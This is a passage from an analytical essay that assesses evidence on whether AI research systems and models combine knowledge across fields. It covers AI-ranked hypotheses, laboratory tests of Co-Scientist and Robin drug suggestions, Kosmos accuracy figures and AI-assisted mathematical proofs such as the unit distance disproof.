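Bao and colleagues trained a model on the ratings. Given two hypotheses about biology, it correctly predicted which one a scientist would rate as more novel 69% of the time, more feasible 62% of the time and more probable 67% of the time. Reviewers of conference papers agreed with one another about 61% of the time. A model can evidently learn specialists' taste, but the researchers didn't check whether the preferred hypotheses turned out to be true.

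The effect of training also depends on which rating the model is trained on. Familiar hypotheses scored higher for probability but lower for novelty, so a model trained only on novelty might prefer distant ideas, including silly ones. Training on citations would have a different effect, because papers with surprising combinations tend to be cited more. Training on experimental outcomes avoids the discount in principle, but only if enough cross-field projects have been carried out, and there will be few if funders reject most of them.

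It is therefore plausible that models trained to imitate specialists learn to mark down cross-field ideas as specialists do, and the ratings do favour familiar work. The argument still needs a test on cross-field ideas whose results are known. It would be much stronger if a model trained on specialists' ratings gave low scores to ideas that later succeeded, and a model trained on outcomes didn't.

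### Does AI widen the range of ideas?

When Si and colleagues had their system write 4,000 short ideas on each topic, only about 200 differed enough from earlier ones to count as distinct, even though the prompt listed the titles of previous ideas and asked the model not to repeat them. Gupta and Pruthi compared the titles of this system's proposals with those of human papers on the same topics and found that the model's titles were spread about 24% less widely. Titles are a crude measure of ideas, but both results suggest that asking a model for more ideas soon brings diminishing returns.

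Bao and colleagues compared 26 models and found that models of a newer kind, which reason before answering, produced more varied hypotheses than the others. They couldn't establish whether these hypotheses were more or less varied than those of scientists. But every model was less likely than the scientists to propose that two things are unrelated or that a treatment has no effect. A model that seldom proposes such negative hypotheses may miss evidence in one field that undermines a popular belief in another.

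AI could also narrow science through the way scientists use it. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2026) examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. The study used a language model to identify about 311,000 that applied AI methods, and mapped papers so that similar ones were close together. Batches of AI papers covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics than batches of other papers. AI papers also led to 22% less follow-on engagement between scientists. Yet scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations, so individuals have a strong incentive to use it even if their field becomes narrower.

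Hao and colleagues found that AI work was concentrated where data were plentiful, while a topic's popularity or funding explained little. This is a plausible reason for the narrowing, because a method that learns from data is of little use without them. But the 4.63% difference is small, and papers that share a type of method may resemble one another for that reason alone. Most of the AI in the study was also older software that finds patterns in measurements, which is very different from a language model trained on papers from many fields. Early results for language models showed the same pattern, though Hao and colleagues call them preliminary.

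AI can have the opposite effect when it supplies data that a neglected subject lacked. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins, including many whose structure nobody had worked out in a laboratory. Hill and Stein (2026) report in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* that basic research on proteins without a previously known structure then grew by 15% to 40% relative to research on proteins that already had one. They found no sign so far that early-stage drug development had also increased.

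## Laboratory tests of hypotheses proposed by AI systems

A laboratory experiment can contradict even a hypothesis that reviewers rate highly. Scientists have run such experiments on ideas from several AI systems. The best known of these systems are Google's Co-Scientist and Robin, from FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory in San Francisco. Each consists of several AI agents, which are language models that have different instructions and pass work to one another. Their developers released preprints in 2025, and *Nature* published revised papers in May 2026. According to the journal's press release, *Artificial intelligence* (Nature Asia, 2026), Co-Scientist used Gemini 2.0, while Robin used OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7. These models are now several generations old.

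### How the systems generate and rank ideas

A scientist gives Co-Scientist a research goal in ordinary language and can attach papers. One agent searches the literature and writes hypotheses, and another criticises them for errors and lack of novelty. A third runs a tournament that compares hypotheses in pairs, sometimes through a simulated debate. Other agents group similar ideas, combine or rewrite the strongest ones, and summarise recurring criticisms for the next round. The model isn't retrained between rounds, so any improvement comes from the text the agents pass on.

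Robin starts with only the name of a disease. Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Robin*, describe the steps:

1. An agent called Crow reads about the disease, and Robin proposes ten mechanisms that might cause it, each with a laboratory test.
2. A language model acting as judge compares the ten in pairs, and Robin keeps the winner.
3. Robin proposes 30 drugs that might act on that mechanism, a second agent called Falcon writes a report on each, and the judge ranks them.
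4. People choose drugs from the top of the list and run the experiment.
5. A third agent, Finch, analyses the data, up to ten times independently, and Robin uses the results to propose more drugs or a follow-up experiment.

Both tournaments turn wins and losses into a ranking with the same basic formula. Each hypothesis $i$ has a strength $s_i$, and the probability that it beats hypothesis $j$ is

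$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\frac{s_i}{s_i+s_j}$$

A hypothesis three times as strong as its rival should win 75% of their contests. Thirty drugs form 435 possible pairs, and Robin's judge compares 300 of these at random, so each drug is in 20 contests on average. The strengths summarise the judge's preferences, so a false hypothesis can win if it is persuasive.

Robin's judge also imitates specialists. Ghareeb and colleagues asked experts to compare some of Robin's proposals, then had another model use their choices to write the judge's instructions. On average, 7.25 of the judge's top ten proposals were also in the experts' top ten. When shown the same pair again, the judge repeated its choice 88% of the time and the experts 61%. The judge evidently applies the experts' preferences more consistently than they do, which is useful, but it may also share their tendency to mark down ideas from outside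 their field.

### Drugs for acute myeloid leukaemia

Google's team first asked Co-Scientist for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Cancer specialists chose five of its suggestions, and laboratory staff measured how many leukaemia cells survived at different doses. Three of the five drugs worked: binimetinib, pacritinib and cerivastatin. Binimetinib halved the survival of one type of leukaemia cell at 7 nanomolar, a concentration low enough to be realistic in patients.

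Binimetinib is a melanoma drug that blocks a growth signal called MEK, so suggesting it for leukaemia combined knowledge of melanoma treatment and leukaemia biology. By 2014, however, doctors had already tested another MEK inhibitor, selumetinib, in leukaemia patients. The suggestion was reasonable, but it was closer to finding an answer specialists already had than to producing a new one.

The team then looked for drugs with no earlier evidence in this disease and tested three. One of them, KIRA6, halved the survival of another type of leukaemia cell at 13 nanomolar. KIRA6 blocks IRE1α, a protein that helps cells cope with misfolded proteins, so the idea combined research on cell stress with research on leukaemia. Sun and colleagues had already reported in 2016 that blocking IRE1α kills leukaemia cells, although KIRA6 itself may have been new to the disease. KIRA6 also blocks KIT, a growth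 signal in some leukaemias, so the cells may have died for a reason other than the one proposed.

The *Nature* version adds drug combinations, which also showed potential benefits in leukaemia cells. According to Nature Asia, the researchers say all of these treatments still need rigorous preclinical and clinical testing. A treatment must also spare healthy blood cells at the dose that kills cancerous ones, which many drugs that kill cancer cells in a dish fail to do.

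### Targets for liver fibrosis

The liver study compares an AI system's choices with a specialist's own, which is rare in this field. Gary Peltz, a geneticist at Stanford University, studies liver fibrosis, in which scar tissue builds up in the liver. PsyPost's *Google's AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery* reports that Peltz's team used a single prompt to ask Co-Scientist which epigenomic mechanisms might be worth targeting. Epigenomic mechanisms are chemical changes that affect how active a gene is without changing its DNA sequence.

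Co-Scientist suggested three targets: a family of enzymes called histone deacetylases, the enzyme DNMT1 and the protein BRD4. The researchers exposed organoids, small clusters of human liver cells grown in the laboratory, to a signal that causes scarring, then tested drugs against each target. Drugs against two of the three targets reduced the scarring. Google DeepMind's *Uncovering repurposed medicines to fight liver fibrosis* (2026) reports that one of these drugs, the cancer drug vorinostat, reduced one measure of the cells' response by 91%. Neither of the two candidates that Peltz picked himself worked.

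Two of Co-Scientist's three candidates succeeded and neither of the specialist's two did. This is encouraging, but five tests are too few to show that the system chose better. If the two successes had been distributed at random among the five candidates, both would have come from Co-Scientist's list 30% of the time. The comparison also involves only one specialist, who may have been unlucky.

The idea connected cancer drugs that act on the epigenome to the biology of liver scarring, but Peltz's prompt had already named both subjects. Google DeepMind also acknowledges that a handful of papers had linked one of the drugs to the disease, and Ding and colleagues had already proposed BRD4 as a target for liver fibrosis in 2015. Co-Scientist seems to have been good at picking promising leads out of a large literature, which is a form of research taste, but the study is much weaker evidence that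 it found a new connection.

### How pieces of DNA spread between bacterial species

The bacterial test came closer to a conclusion missing from the literature. A phage is a virus that infects bacteria. Its DNA is held in a shell called a capsid, and it usually has a tail that attaches to a bacterium and lets the DNA in. Some bacteria carry stretches of DNA called phage-inducible chromosomal islands (PICIs), which spread by using parts of phages.

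A group led by José Penadés at Imperial College London studied phage-inducible chromosomal islands (PICIs) that make their own capsids. Alqurainy, Miguel-Romero and colleagues (2023), in *A widespread family of phage-inducible chromosomal islands only steals bacteriophage tails*, reported that these PICIs need only a tail from a phage. The group also found them in many bacterial species, which was puzzling because a given phage's tail usually recognises only a narrow range of bacteria.

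After years of experiments, He and colleagues (2025) showed in *Chimeric infective particles expand species boundaries in phage-inducible chromosomal island mobilization* that capsids carrying the islands' DNA can join tails from phages other than the one that helped to produce them. Different tails let the same DNA enter different species. Before publishing this result, Penadés and his colleagues asked Co-Scientist how the same DNA enters different species and gave it some background. About two days later, its top-ranked hypothesis matched their finding. Gottweis, Penadés and colleagues (2025), in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*, present asking a question with a known but unpublished answer as a way to test a system without waiting decades to find out whether its hypothesis is right.

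The result had not been published, which greatly reduces the risk of leakage. But critics objected that the background included the 2023 paper, which had already reported in its title that these elements steal phage tails to spread. *PICI thieves* (Schmidt, Faith and Secor, 2023), a commentary in the same journal issue, had also made the point briefly. For anyone who knows that a PICI needs only a tail, the obvious guess about how it enters other species is that it uses other tails.

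Penadés replied that everything had been published, but in different pieces, and that the system had put them together. This concedes much of the objection, but Co-Scientist did take a step that the 2023 paper had not. The researchers had at first assumed that a PICI could use tails only from phages infecting the same cell, and later discovered that capsids can pick up tails outside it. The system may have reached the answer quickly because it ignored this assumption or gave it less weight. Outsiders sometimes solve problems for the same reason, though ignoring what specialists believe helps only when the specialists are wrong.

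The two bodies of knowledge were how PICIs make capsids and how phage tails determine which bacteria a phage can enter. Penadés's group knew both, so the test provides little evidence about combining distant fields. It also doesn't show that the system exceeded the specialists, because they had reached the same conclusion first. The specialists also chose the question. Imperial College London's *Google's AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers* quotes Penadés as saying that the team needed to set a question "that we had already explored ourselves".

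Comparing two days with several years is also misleading because the researchers spent much of those years establishing that the hypothesis was true. Tiago Costa, who worked on the project, gives a more modest estimate of the benefit in a Chinese news feature, *AI参与科研方式发生深刻变化* (张, 2026). He compares a discovery to a 100-metre race that scientists with an AI assistant might start from the 30-metre mark.

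### Robin and dry macular degeneration

FutureHouse gave Robin a more open task, naming a disease but no mechanism or drug. The disease was dry age-related macular degeneration, a leading cause of blindness with few treatments. Robin reviewed 151 papers and chose to target the retinal pigment epithelium, a layer of cells behind the retina. These cells engulf worn-out pieces of the eye's light-sensing cells, a process called phagocytosis, but they do it less well in people with the disease. Robin proposed looking for drugs that increase phagocytosis.

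The researchers treated a line of these cells with each drug for an hour, then added particles that glow in the acidic compartment where a cell digests what it has engulfed. Three hours later they measured the glow and compared it with that of untreated cells. In the first round, a laboratory compound called Y-27632 increased phagocytosis. It blocks an enzyme called ROCK, so Robin's next list included ripasudil, a ROCK inhibitor approved in Japan for glaucoma. Ripasudil increased phagocytosis 7.5-fold in Finch's analysis and 1.75-fold in a human scientist's analysis of the same data.

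Both analyses point in the same direction, but the gap between their results is large and its cause is unclear. The human analysis included an extra correction for background light, which Ghareeb and colleagues say was minimal. The finding that ripasudil outperformed Y-27632 is also limited, because the researchers used ripasudil at 100 micromolar and Y-27632 at only 20. They acknowledge that a proper comparison would need other doses and longer exposure.

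Robin had suggested using pieces of light-sensing cells, which the epithelium engulfs in the eye, but the researchers used commercial particles made from bacteria because these were available. Cells may handle the two differently. If the main problem in an ageing eye is that cells can't digest what they have already engulfed, making them engulf more could be harmful.

Robin also proposed measuring gene activity in cells treated with Y-27632. Finch found a threefold increase in the activity of *ABCA1*, a gene for a pump that removes fats from cells. *ABCA1* could be a new drug target, since fatty deposits are a feature of the disease. But the experiment does not show that the pump increases phagocytosis or protects sight.

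### Was ripasudil a new idea?

Robin's reasoning closely follows the ABC model. One literature linked ROCK inhibitors to phagocytosis in these cells, and another linked poor phagocytosis to dry macular degeneration. Ghareeb and colleagues traced Robin's first suggestion to a single paper, which had shown that Y-27632 improves phagocytosis in poorly performing cells from human donors. Swanson hoped a search would make use of a neglected finding in roughly this way.

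But both literatures concern the same layer of cells in the eye. Researchers had also proposed ROCK inhibitors for the wet form of the disease, in which abnormal blood vessels grow under the retina. Tran reports in *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness* that readers of the preprint pointed to such work, including a 2017 review of ROCK as a target in retinal disease. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording, who was not involved in the study, doubted that the idea would have surprised specialists and said he thought FutureHouse's researchers readily admitted this.

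FutureHouse replied that, to its knowledge, nobody had proposed ROCK inhibitors for the dry form, and that it would have been very hard to reach the idea without the agents. Ali Ghareeb, an ophthalmologist, stressed that the two forms differ in their genetic risks and diverge as they progress. His colleague Andrew White took the complaint that the idea was obvious in retrospect as a sign that people found it credible. FutureHouse's claim of novelty may well be correct, but it is narrow. An eye specialist who knew of ROCK inhibitors for wet disease needed only a small step to think of them for the dry form. As with Swanson's cases, some specialists may have had the idea without publishing it.

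The *Nature* version gives more attention to a different compound, KL001, an experimental drug that acts on the body's daily clock. The preprint listed KL001 among its test compounds but did not discuss it. In a May 2026 update to *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*, Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2025) highlight the drug and report that nobody had given it to people or proposed it for macular degeneration, and that to their knowledge the mechanism was new too. The published study also includes tests in cells from human donors, which are usually a better model of the eye than a long-established cell line.

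KL001 is the better example of combining knowledge across fields, because research on biological clocks is further from eye medicine than one eye disease is from another. However, the link between the two fields was already well known. Biologists have understood since the 1970s that these cells engulf most of their material soon after light appears each day. Robin used that fact to propose a drug, which apparently no eye specialist had done in print.

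### Where Kosmos makes its mistakes

Members of the same group later built Kosmos, which works on data that a scientist already has. It runs for up to 12 hours, reads about 1,500 papers, analyses the data in many separate attempts and writes a report in which every statement cites either a paper or the code behind it (Mitchener et al., 2025). Independent scientists checked 102 statements from its reports.

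| Type of statement | Judged accurate |
|---|---|
| Results of data analysis | 85.5% |
| Claims about the literature | 82.1% |
| Synthesis, which interprets the two together | 57.9% |

Overall, 79.4% of the statements were accurate, but accuracy was low for synthesis. Combining facts correctly is harder than finding them, and integrating knowledge across fields depends on it. The sample is small. The percentages imply that only 19 statements involved synthesis and 11 of those were accurate, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. Some of the errors may also be disagreements, because interpretations are harder to judge than calculations.

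Mitchener and colleagues present seven discoveries by Kosmos, in fields from neuroscience to materials science. Three reproduced findings by human researchers that Kosmos had not accessed. The other four were new, though most rest on patterns in existing data rather than new experiments. In a later example from the Chinese feature, a Stanford geneticist gave Kosmos a dataset with 30 million rows. Kosmos ignored a column that distinguished two kinds of DNA region, and found a previously unnoticed characteristic of cancer cells only after the geneticist corrected it.

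The same feature describes a Co-Scientist proposal that crosses fields more boldly than any of the tested ones. Dewpoint Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, was trying to treat cancer by dissolving condensates, which are droplets of molecules inside cells. Co-Scientist suggested gluing the droplets together instead, using click chemistry (a set of reactions that join molecules quickly and reliably), so that cells can't read the cancer gene *MYC*. The company's researchers had never considered this and found it attractive in concept, but the feature reports no experiment testing it.

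### How much a few successes can show

In all of these studies, people chose the diseases, selected which suggestions to test, set the doses and decided which results to publish. Specialists rejected most of Co-Scientist's leukaemia suggestions before any experiment, so the three successes out of five measure the system and the specialists together. Measuring how often the system is right by itself would require testing a random sample of its suggestions.

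Failures are also hard to count. The main text of the Robin preprint describes tests of five treatments and then ten more, but its methods section lists 20. FutureHouse's announcement gives ten for the first round, which may explain the difference. The total matters because if a useless drug has a 5% chance of appearing to work, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 useless drugs will appear to work. Ripasudil's result is unlikely to be due to chance, since a second drug that blocks the same enzyme also worked.

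Few of these studies compare the system's ideas with ideas from another source. A better test would give specialists the same question, the same papers and the same two days, then test their suggestions alongside the system's without telling the laboratory which were which. It would also include drugs picked at random, because many drugs affect cells in a dish at high doses. If 40% of the system's ideas worked and 20% of the specialists' did, researchers would need about 80 ideas from each to detect the difference reliably. Testing that many would be expensive in patients but feasible with a cell test like Robin's.

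Even a well-controlled cell test is weak evidence that a treatment will help patients. The trade association BIO calculated that cancer drugs entering human trials between 2011 and 2020 had only about a 5% chance of approval, though most of these drugs had looked promising in cells and animals. None of the treatments in this section has yet been shown to help a patient with the disease for which the AI system proposed it. Baricitinib, which an older kind of search identified as a possible treatment for COVID-19, has stronger clinical evidence than any of them.

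More experiments should eventually settle how good these systems are, but they will take time. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) describes the cycle from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis as "still often anecdotal". Biomedical tests are also slow and expensive, which limits outcome training in this field.

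## Mathematical proofs that carry methods from one field to another

Mathematics avoids most of the problems that make laboratory results slow to obtain and hard to interpret. Anyone who can follow the steps of a proof can check its conclusion, whichever fields the ideas came from. If someone writes the proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a computer can check every step, so a cross-field proof doesn't have to depend on reviewers who can judge only half of it. Leakage is also less of a concern, because a model can't have memorised the solution to a problem that nobody has solved.

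### How a model disproved the unit distance conjecture

In 1946, the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly 1 apart. Evenly spaced points on a line give *n* − 1 such pairs, and a square grid gives about 2*n*. Erdős noticed that the grid gives many more such pairs if one picks a longer distance that occurs often, then shrinks the grid until that distance equals 1.

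For example, 1,105 is a sum of two squares in four ways: 33² + 4², 32² + 9², 31² + 12² and 24² + 23². Changing the signs and order of the numbers being squared gives 32 different steps of length √1105 from one grid point to another. If the grid is shrunk by a factor of √1105, each point far from the edge has 32 neighbours at distance 1, compared with four in the ordinary grid.

The number 32 comes from factorisation. If one writes the grid point (*a*, *b*) as the complex number *a* + *bi*, the grid becomes a number system called the Gaussian integers. In this system, some ordinary primes split into two factors, such as 5 = (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*). Since 1,105 is 5 × 13 × 17 and all three primes split, choosing one factor from each gives 2³ = 8 numbers, and multiplying these by 1, −1, *i* or −*i* gives 32. Each further prime that splits doubles the number of neighbours, but a prime *p* also makes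 the grid need about *p* times as many points. The suitable primes (5, 13, 17, 29, 37 and so on) keep getting larger, so each doubling costs more than the last. Erdős's construction gives about

$$n^{1+C/\log\log n}$$

pairs, where *C* is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. Erdős conjectured that every arrangement has this limitation, so that the maximum is $n^{1+o(1)}$, where $o(1)$ stands for a quantity that tends to zero. The best proven upper limit, from 1984, is a constant times $n^{4/3}$.

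On May 20, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its unreleased models had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of *n*, the model's construction gives at least $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number.

The construction avoids the shortage of small primes by changing the number system. The Gaussian integers belong to the simplest of many number fields, which extend the ordinary fractions by adding solutions of equations. In a field of higher degree, a single prime can split into many factors. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified version of the proof that uses only the prime 101, which splits into *f* pairs of factors in a field of degree 2*f*. As *f* grows, the number of ways to choose factors grows exponentially. The model thus enlarged the field while keeping the primes fixed,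 instead of using more and more primes in one field as Erdős had done.

The whole numbers of such a field form a regular lattice in a space with *f* complex dimensions. The proof takes the lattice points in a bounded region and projects them onto one of those dimensions, which is an ordinary plane. It uses a special type of field, called a CM field, in which a number that has size 1 in one dimension has size 1 in all of them. A step of length 1 in the plane is therefore also a short step in the lattice, and usually stays inside the region. Suppose the region holds about $A^f$ points, each with about $B^f$ neighbours at distance 1. Writing *n* for $A^f$, the number of pairs is roughly

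$$\tfrac12 A^f B^f=\tfrac12\,n^{1+\log B/\log A}$$

As *f* grows, the exponent no longer shrinks towards 1. If *B* is above 1, δ is roughly log *B* / log *A*.

Two things could push *B* below 1. High-degree fields usually have a large discriminant, so their whole numbers are thinly spread and few of them fit in the region. Factorisation also works less well in many fields, so only some choices of factors correspond to an actual number. The class number *h* measures this failure, and at least one in *h* of the choices is usable. Keeping the discriminant small also limits the class number, so the proof needs an infinite sequence of fields in which the degree rises, the discriminant grows slowly enough and 101 always splits. Golod and Shafarevich showed in the 1960s how to build such sequences, called infinite class field towers. Number theorists later used the towers to design codes and pack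 spheres, but were surprised that they had anything to do with distances in the plane.

OpenAI's proof gave no value for δ. The simplified version gives about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, and Sawin (2026), in *An Explicit Lower Bound for the Unit Distance Problem*, raised this to 0.014. Ignoring a constant factor, $n^{0.014}$ is only about 25 when *n* is 10¹⁰⁰, so the gain would be too small to notice in any arrangement a person could draw. But as *n* grows, the new construction eventually beats Erdős's by an arbitrarily large factor, which disproves the conjecture.

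### Breadth, patience and doubt

Alon and colleagues trace the proof's argument about class numbers to work by Ellenberg and Venkatesh, and its method for controlling which primes split to work by Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna. The new step was to apply fields of ever higher degree to this problem. The result is a clear case of skill generalization, because specialists had published the parts of the proof but none had solved the problem.

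Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, lists four conditions that a human solver would have had to meet:

1. Spend a lot of time thinking about the conjecture.
2. Seriously try to disprove it, although Erdős often said he believed it.
3. Expect enough from other number fields to spend a lot of time exploring them.
4. Know enough class field theory to recognise that existing results could supply the right fields.

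The fourth condition is mainly about breadth, and there is good evidence that it mattered. According to Noga Alon, every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem. Yet Timothy Gowers, a leading combinatorialist who had considered it briefly, says he lacks the background in algebraic number theory to assess the disproof in detail. Arul Shankar and Melanie Matchett Wood, who both know the number theory well, had never heard of the problem. The gap between the two fields resembles the one between the literatures on magnesium and migraine.

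Jacob Tsimerman's experience suggests that breadth was not enough. Tsimerman, a number theorist who won a Fields Medal in July 2026, had tried to build a counterexample from number fields of bounded degree. He thought of letting the degree increase, but found this "a very scary dynamic" that takes a great deal of time and often fails. He had the knowledge and was willing to doubt Erdős, but he stopped before reaching the construction. He suggests that AI systems may have an advantage because they can pursue such difficult approaches for longer without being overwhelmed.

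Will Sawin explains why stopping was reasonable. The natural way to generalise the grid is to fix a number field and take more and more of its points. For every field, the main term is then the same as in Erdős's bound, so a mathematician who tried this would see no sign that changing the field could help. The advantage appears only when the field's degree grows while the region stays the same size.

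Doubt about the conjecture seems to have mattered too. Gowers writes that it had never occurred to him to try to disprove it. Shankar read the model's chain of thought and found that the model spent most of its effort looking for a counterexample, trying ideas from many parts of mathematics before reaching the one that worked.

A rough calculation with invented numbers shows why it is hard to credit one condition. Suppose 1,000 mathematicians worked seriously on the problem, 10% of them tried to disprove the conjecture, 10% of those explored number fields, and 5% of those knew enough class field theory. The expected number who met every condition is 0.5. It would have been 10 if everyone had known enough class field theory, or 5 if everyone had tried to disprove the conjecture. The real conditions aren't independent and nobody knows the percentages, but either change could have been enough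 for someone to find the disproof.

Wood believes that the experts who studied the model's proof would have found a counterexample if someone had brought them together a month earlier and they had spent a similar amount of time, but she adds that nobody had a particular reason to do so. If she is right, the model did better than each specialist could have alone, but not better than a well-chosen team could have. As with the burden of knowledge, part of the difficulty was seeing that a geometer and a class field theorist had something to discuss.

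Gowers suggests a way to measure how hard such a proof is to find. Suppose an expert needs *k* bits of hints, followed by time *t*, to reconstruct it. An expert without hints could try every possible sequence of *k* bits, so the difficulty is roughly

$$2^k+t$$

For the unit distance problem, the hints might be to look for a counterexample, to build on the grid, and then to try number fields of increasing degree while keeping the primes small. Gowers guessed that these hints are fairly short in total, and that Guth and Katz's proof on the related problem of counting distinct distances would need many more. On this view, AI had an advantage where a solution needed wide knowledge and a lot of time but few surprising ideas. Gowers doubted that its advantage would stay limited to such problems for two years.

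Human mathematicians soon reused the connection. Erdős expected that for any set of numbers, the collection of all sums of pairs or the collection of all products of pairs, if not both, would be nearly as large as possible. The set {1, 2, 3, 4}, for instance, has 7 different sums and 9 different products. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that four mathematicians, including Bloom, used related techniques to find sets of real numbers for which both collections grow more slowly than expected. The conjecture remains open for whole numbers. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson says in *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance* that humans did almost all the work but took their inspiration directly from the model's result. This supports Wood's view that specialists could carry out such constructions once they had a reason to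 try.

### Old answers and new ones

A problem can look unsolved because people have forgotten the solution. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive posted that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. Bloom, who runs the website that listed them as open, objected that "open" meant only that he didn't know of a solution, and that GPT-5 had found existing answers in published papers. The executive then deleted the post.

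The same mistake soon happened again. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate, posted what he and his friend Liam Price believed was the first autonomous AI solution to an unsolved Erdős problem. Within hours, another user found that Erdős had solved the problem himself in 1977. In January 2026, a team led by Google DeepMind reported that it had examined 700 problems and found four new solutions and nine older ones that had been forgotten.

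Finding a forgotten proof is skill selection, like recovering Vosgerau's neglected paper on magnesium. It can be very useful, because the terminology has often changed and nobody has time to search everything. But if a model presents an old proof as its own, people can easily mistake it for a new discovery. The unit distance result is less likely than most to be an old proof, because specialists had followed the problem for decades and generally believed the opposite of what the model proved.

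The proof of Erdős problem 1196 is a smaller example of carrying a method from one field to another. The problem concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers such as {2, 5, 9, 21} in which no number divides another. The conjecture is that if every member *a* of a primitive set is large, the sum of 1/(*a* log *a*) over the set can't be much more than 1. Price obtained a proof from an OpenAI model. He says he doesn't know enough mathematics to check such solutions himself. The resulting paper, from May 2026, has several accomplished mathematicians as co-authors, including Terence Tao and Jared Duker Lichtman.

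The main idea was to use a Markov chain, a random process in which each step depends only on the current position. Here the process moves through the whole numbers, and of any two numbers it visits, one divides the other. It can therefore visit at most one member of a primitive set, so the chances of visiting each member add up to at most 1. With suitable probabilities for each step, the chance of visiting a large number *a* is close to 1/(*a* log *a*), which gives the bound. Number theorists have long used probability, so the two fields were much closer than plane geometry and class field towers. The proof still shows that experts can study a problem without using a standard tool that would help.

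### Joining known methods and inventing new ones

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 372 results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, improving even slightly on a standard approximation method is as hard as some of the hardest problems in computing. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for many years. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), written by her husband, quotes the messages she sent him that night.

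Proofs in this area usually encode a possible solution so redundantly that a checker can test it by reading only a few symbols. Researchers had relied on a few such codes, including the "long code" and the "short code". Moshkovitz wrote that the model's proof used neither and "invents a completely new bizarre code", which is built recursively. She still thought there might be a more natural proof based on another known code.

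If she is right, the model did more than combine existing methods. That would strengthen the case that AI can exceed specialists, but breadth would explain less of the result, because a model could invent a code within complexity theory without drawing on a distant field. Her description was a first reaction to a paper she found almost unreadable, and Aaronson wrote the next day that people had understood hardly any of the released proofs. The code may seem less foreign once mathematicians have studied it, as the unit distance construction did.

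The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, seems closer to a combination of known methods. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced it on November 20, 2026, after working with the company's model Claude. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides it into two main parts. The arithmetic part limits the size of certain sums over primes, using established tools such as theta lifts, Galois representations and bounds in the style of Iwasawa theory. The analytic part uses the Mellin transform, a standard way to turn such a limit into a statement about where a function equals zero. Most of these tools come from different branches of number theory.

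In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, the neuroscientist Tony Zador, who says he is not a mathematician, tried to measure how broadly the proof draws on different fields. He compared five proofs written in Lean, two found with AI and three by humans, and sorted their files into 35 fields of mathematics. The Riemann proof covered the most fields (12) and had the highest share of links between steps that joined different fields (29%). But the sample is only five proofs, a program sorted the files mainly by their names, and a proof may touch more fields just because it is longer.

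Alpöge made some of the connection himself. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he steered the search from a simpler setting to one that offered a chance of combining two ideas, and he says that Claude made an essential suggestion near the end. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is therefore evidence about an expert working with a model, while OpenAI says that its model disproved the unit distance conjecture autonomously.

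Nobody can yet explain the Riemann proof in ordinary mathematical language. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the proof consists of millions of lines of code, though the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library have "full confidence" that it is correct. The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a real proof must be something people can share and understand. That is a reasonable account of what mathematicians want from proofs, but a model could reach a correct answer that specialists lacked without meeting that standard. The lack of an explanation makes it harder to identify which ideas the proof relies on, so classifying it as a combination of known methods is provisional.

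### Tao on breadth and depth

In a March 2026 interview with Patel (*Terence Tao*), Terence Tao said that AI systems "excel at breadth" and human experts at depth. By then AI had helped solve about 50 Erdős problems, nearly all of which had attracted almost no previous work. The typical solution combined an obscure technique with a result from elsewhere in the literature. Tao said that in papers in the best journals, known methods usually cover about 80% of the problem and someone has to invent a technique for the rest, which he had not yet seen AI do.

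Tao also warned that successes give a misleading impression because people seldom report failures. In systematic tests, an AI tool solved any given problem only 1% or 2% of the time. Later, in May, a separate DeepMind team reported a similar rate for its best agent, which had solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, or 2.5%. In August, OpenAI announced ten more advances by its model Astra, and its researcher Noam Brown added that "we did try other major problems without success", according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

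A low success rate matters less in mathematics than in medicine. DeepMind's team put the cost at a few hundred dollars per problem. If each attempted problem cost $300, the nine solutions cost about $12,000 each. A proof checker can reject failed attempts cheaply, so a model can generate many bad ideas and doesn't need much research taste. In drug discovery, rejecting a bad idea that gets past the initial filter may require a laboratory experiment or a clinical trial.

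Tao had predicted that AI would eventually solve some prestigious problems through "some backdoor" that everyone else had missed. The unit distance result two months later fits that description well. The October results fit his division between breadth and depth less well, especially if the Unique Games proof contains a new technique. That month, according to Zador, Tao still thought the Riemann hypothesis was beyond current AI and expected humans and AI together to make further progress on it around 2050. Alpöge announced the proof five weeks later.

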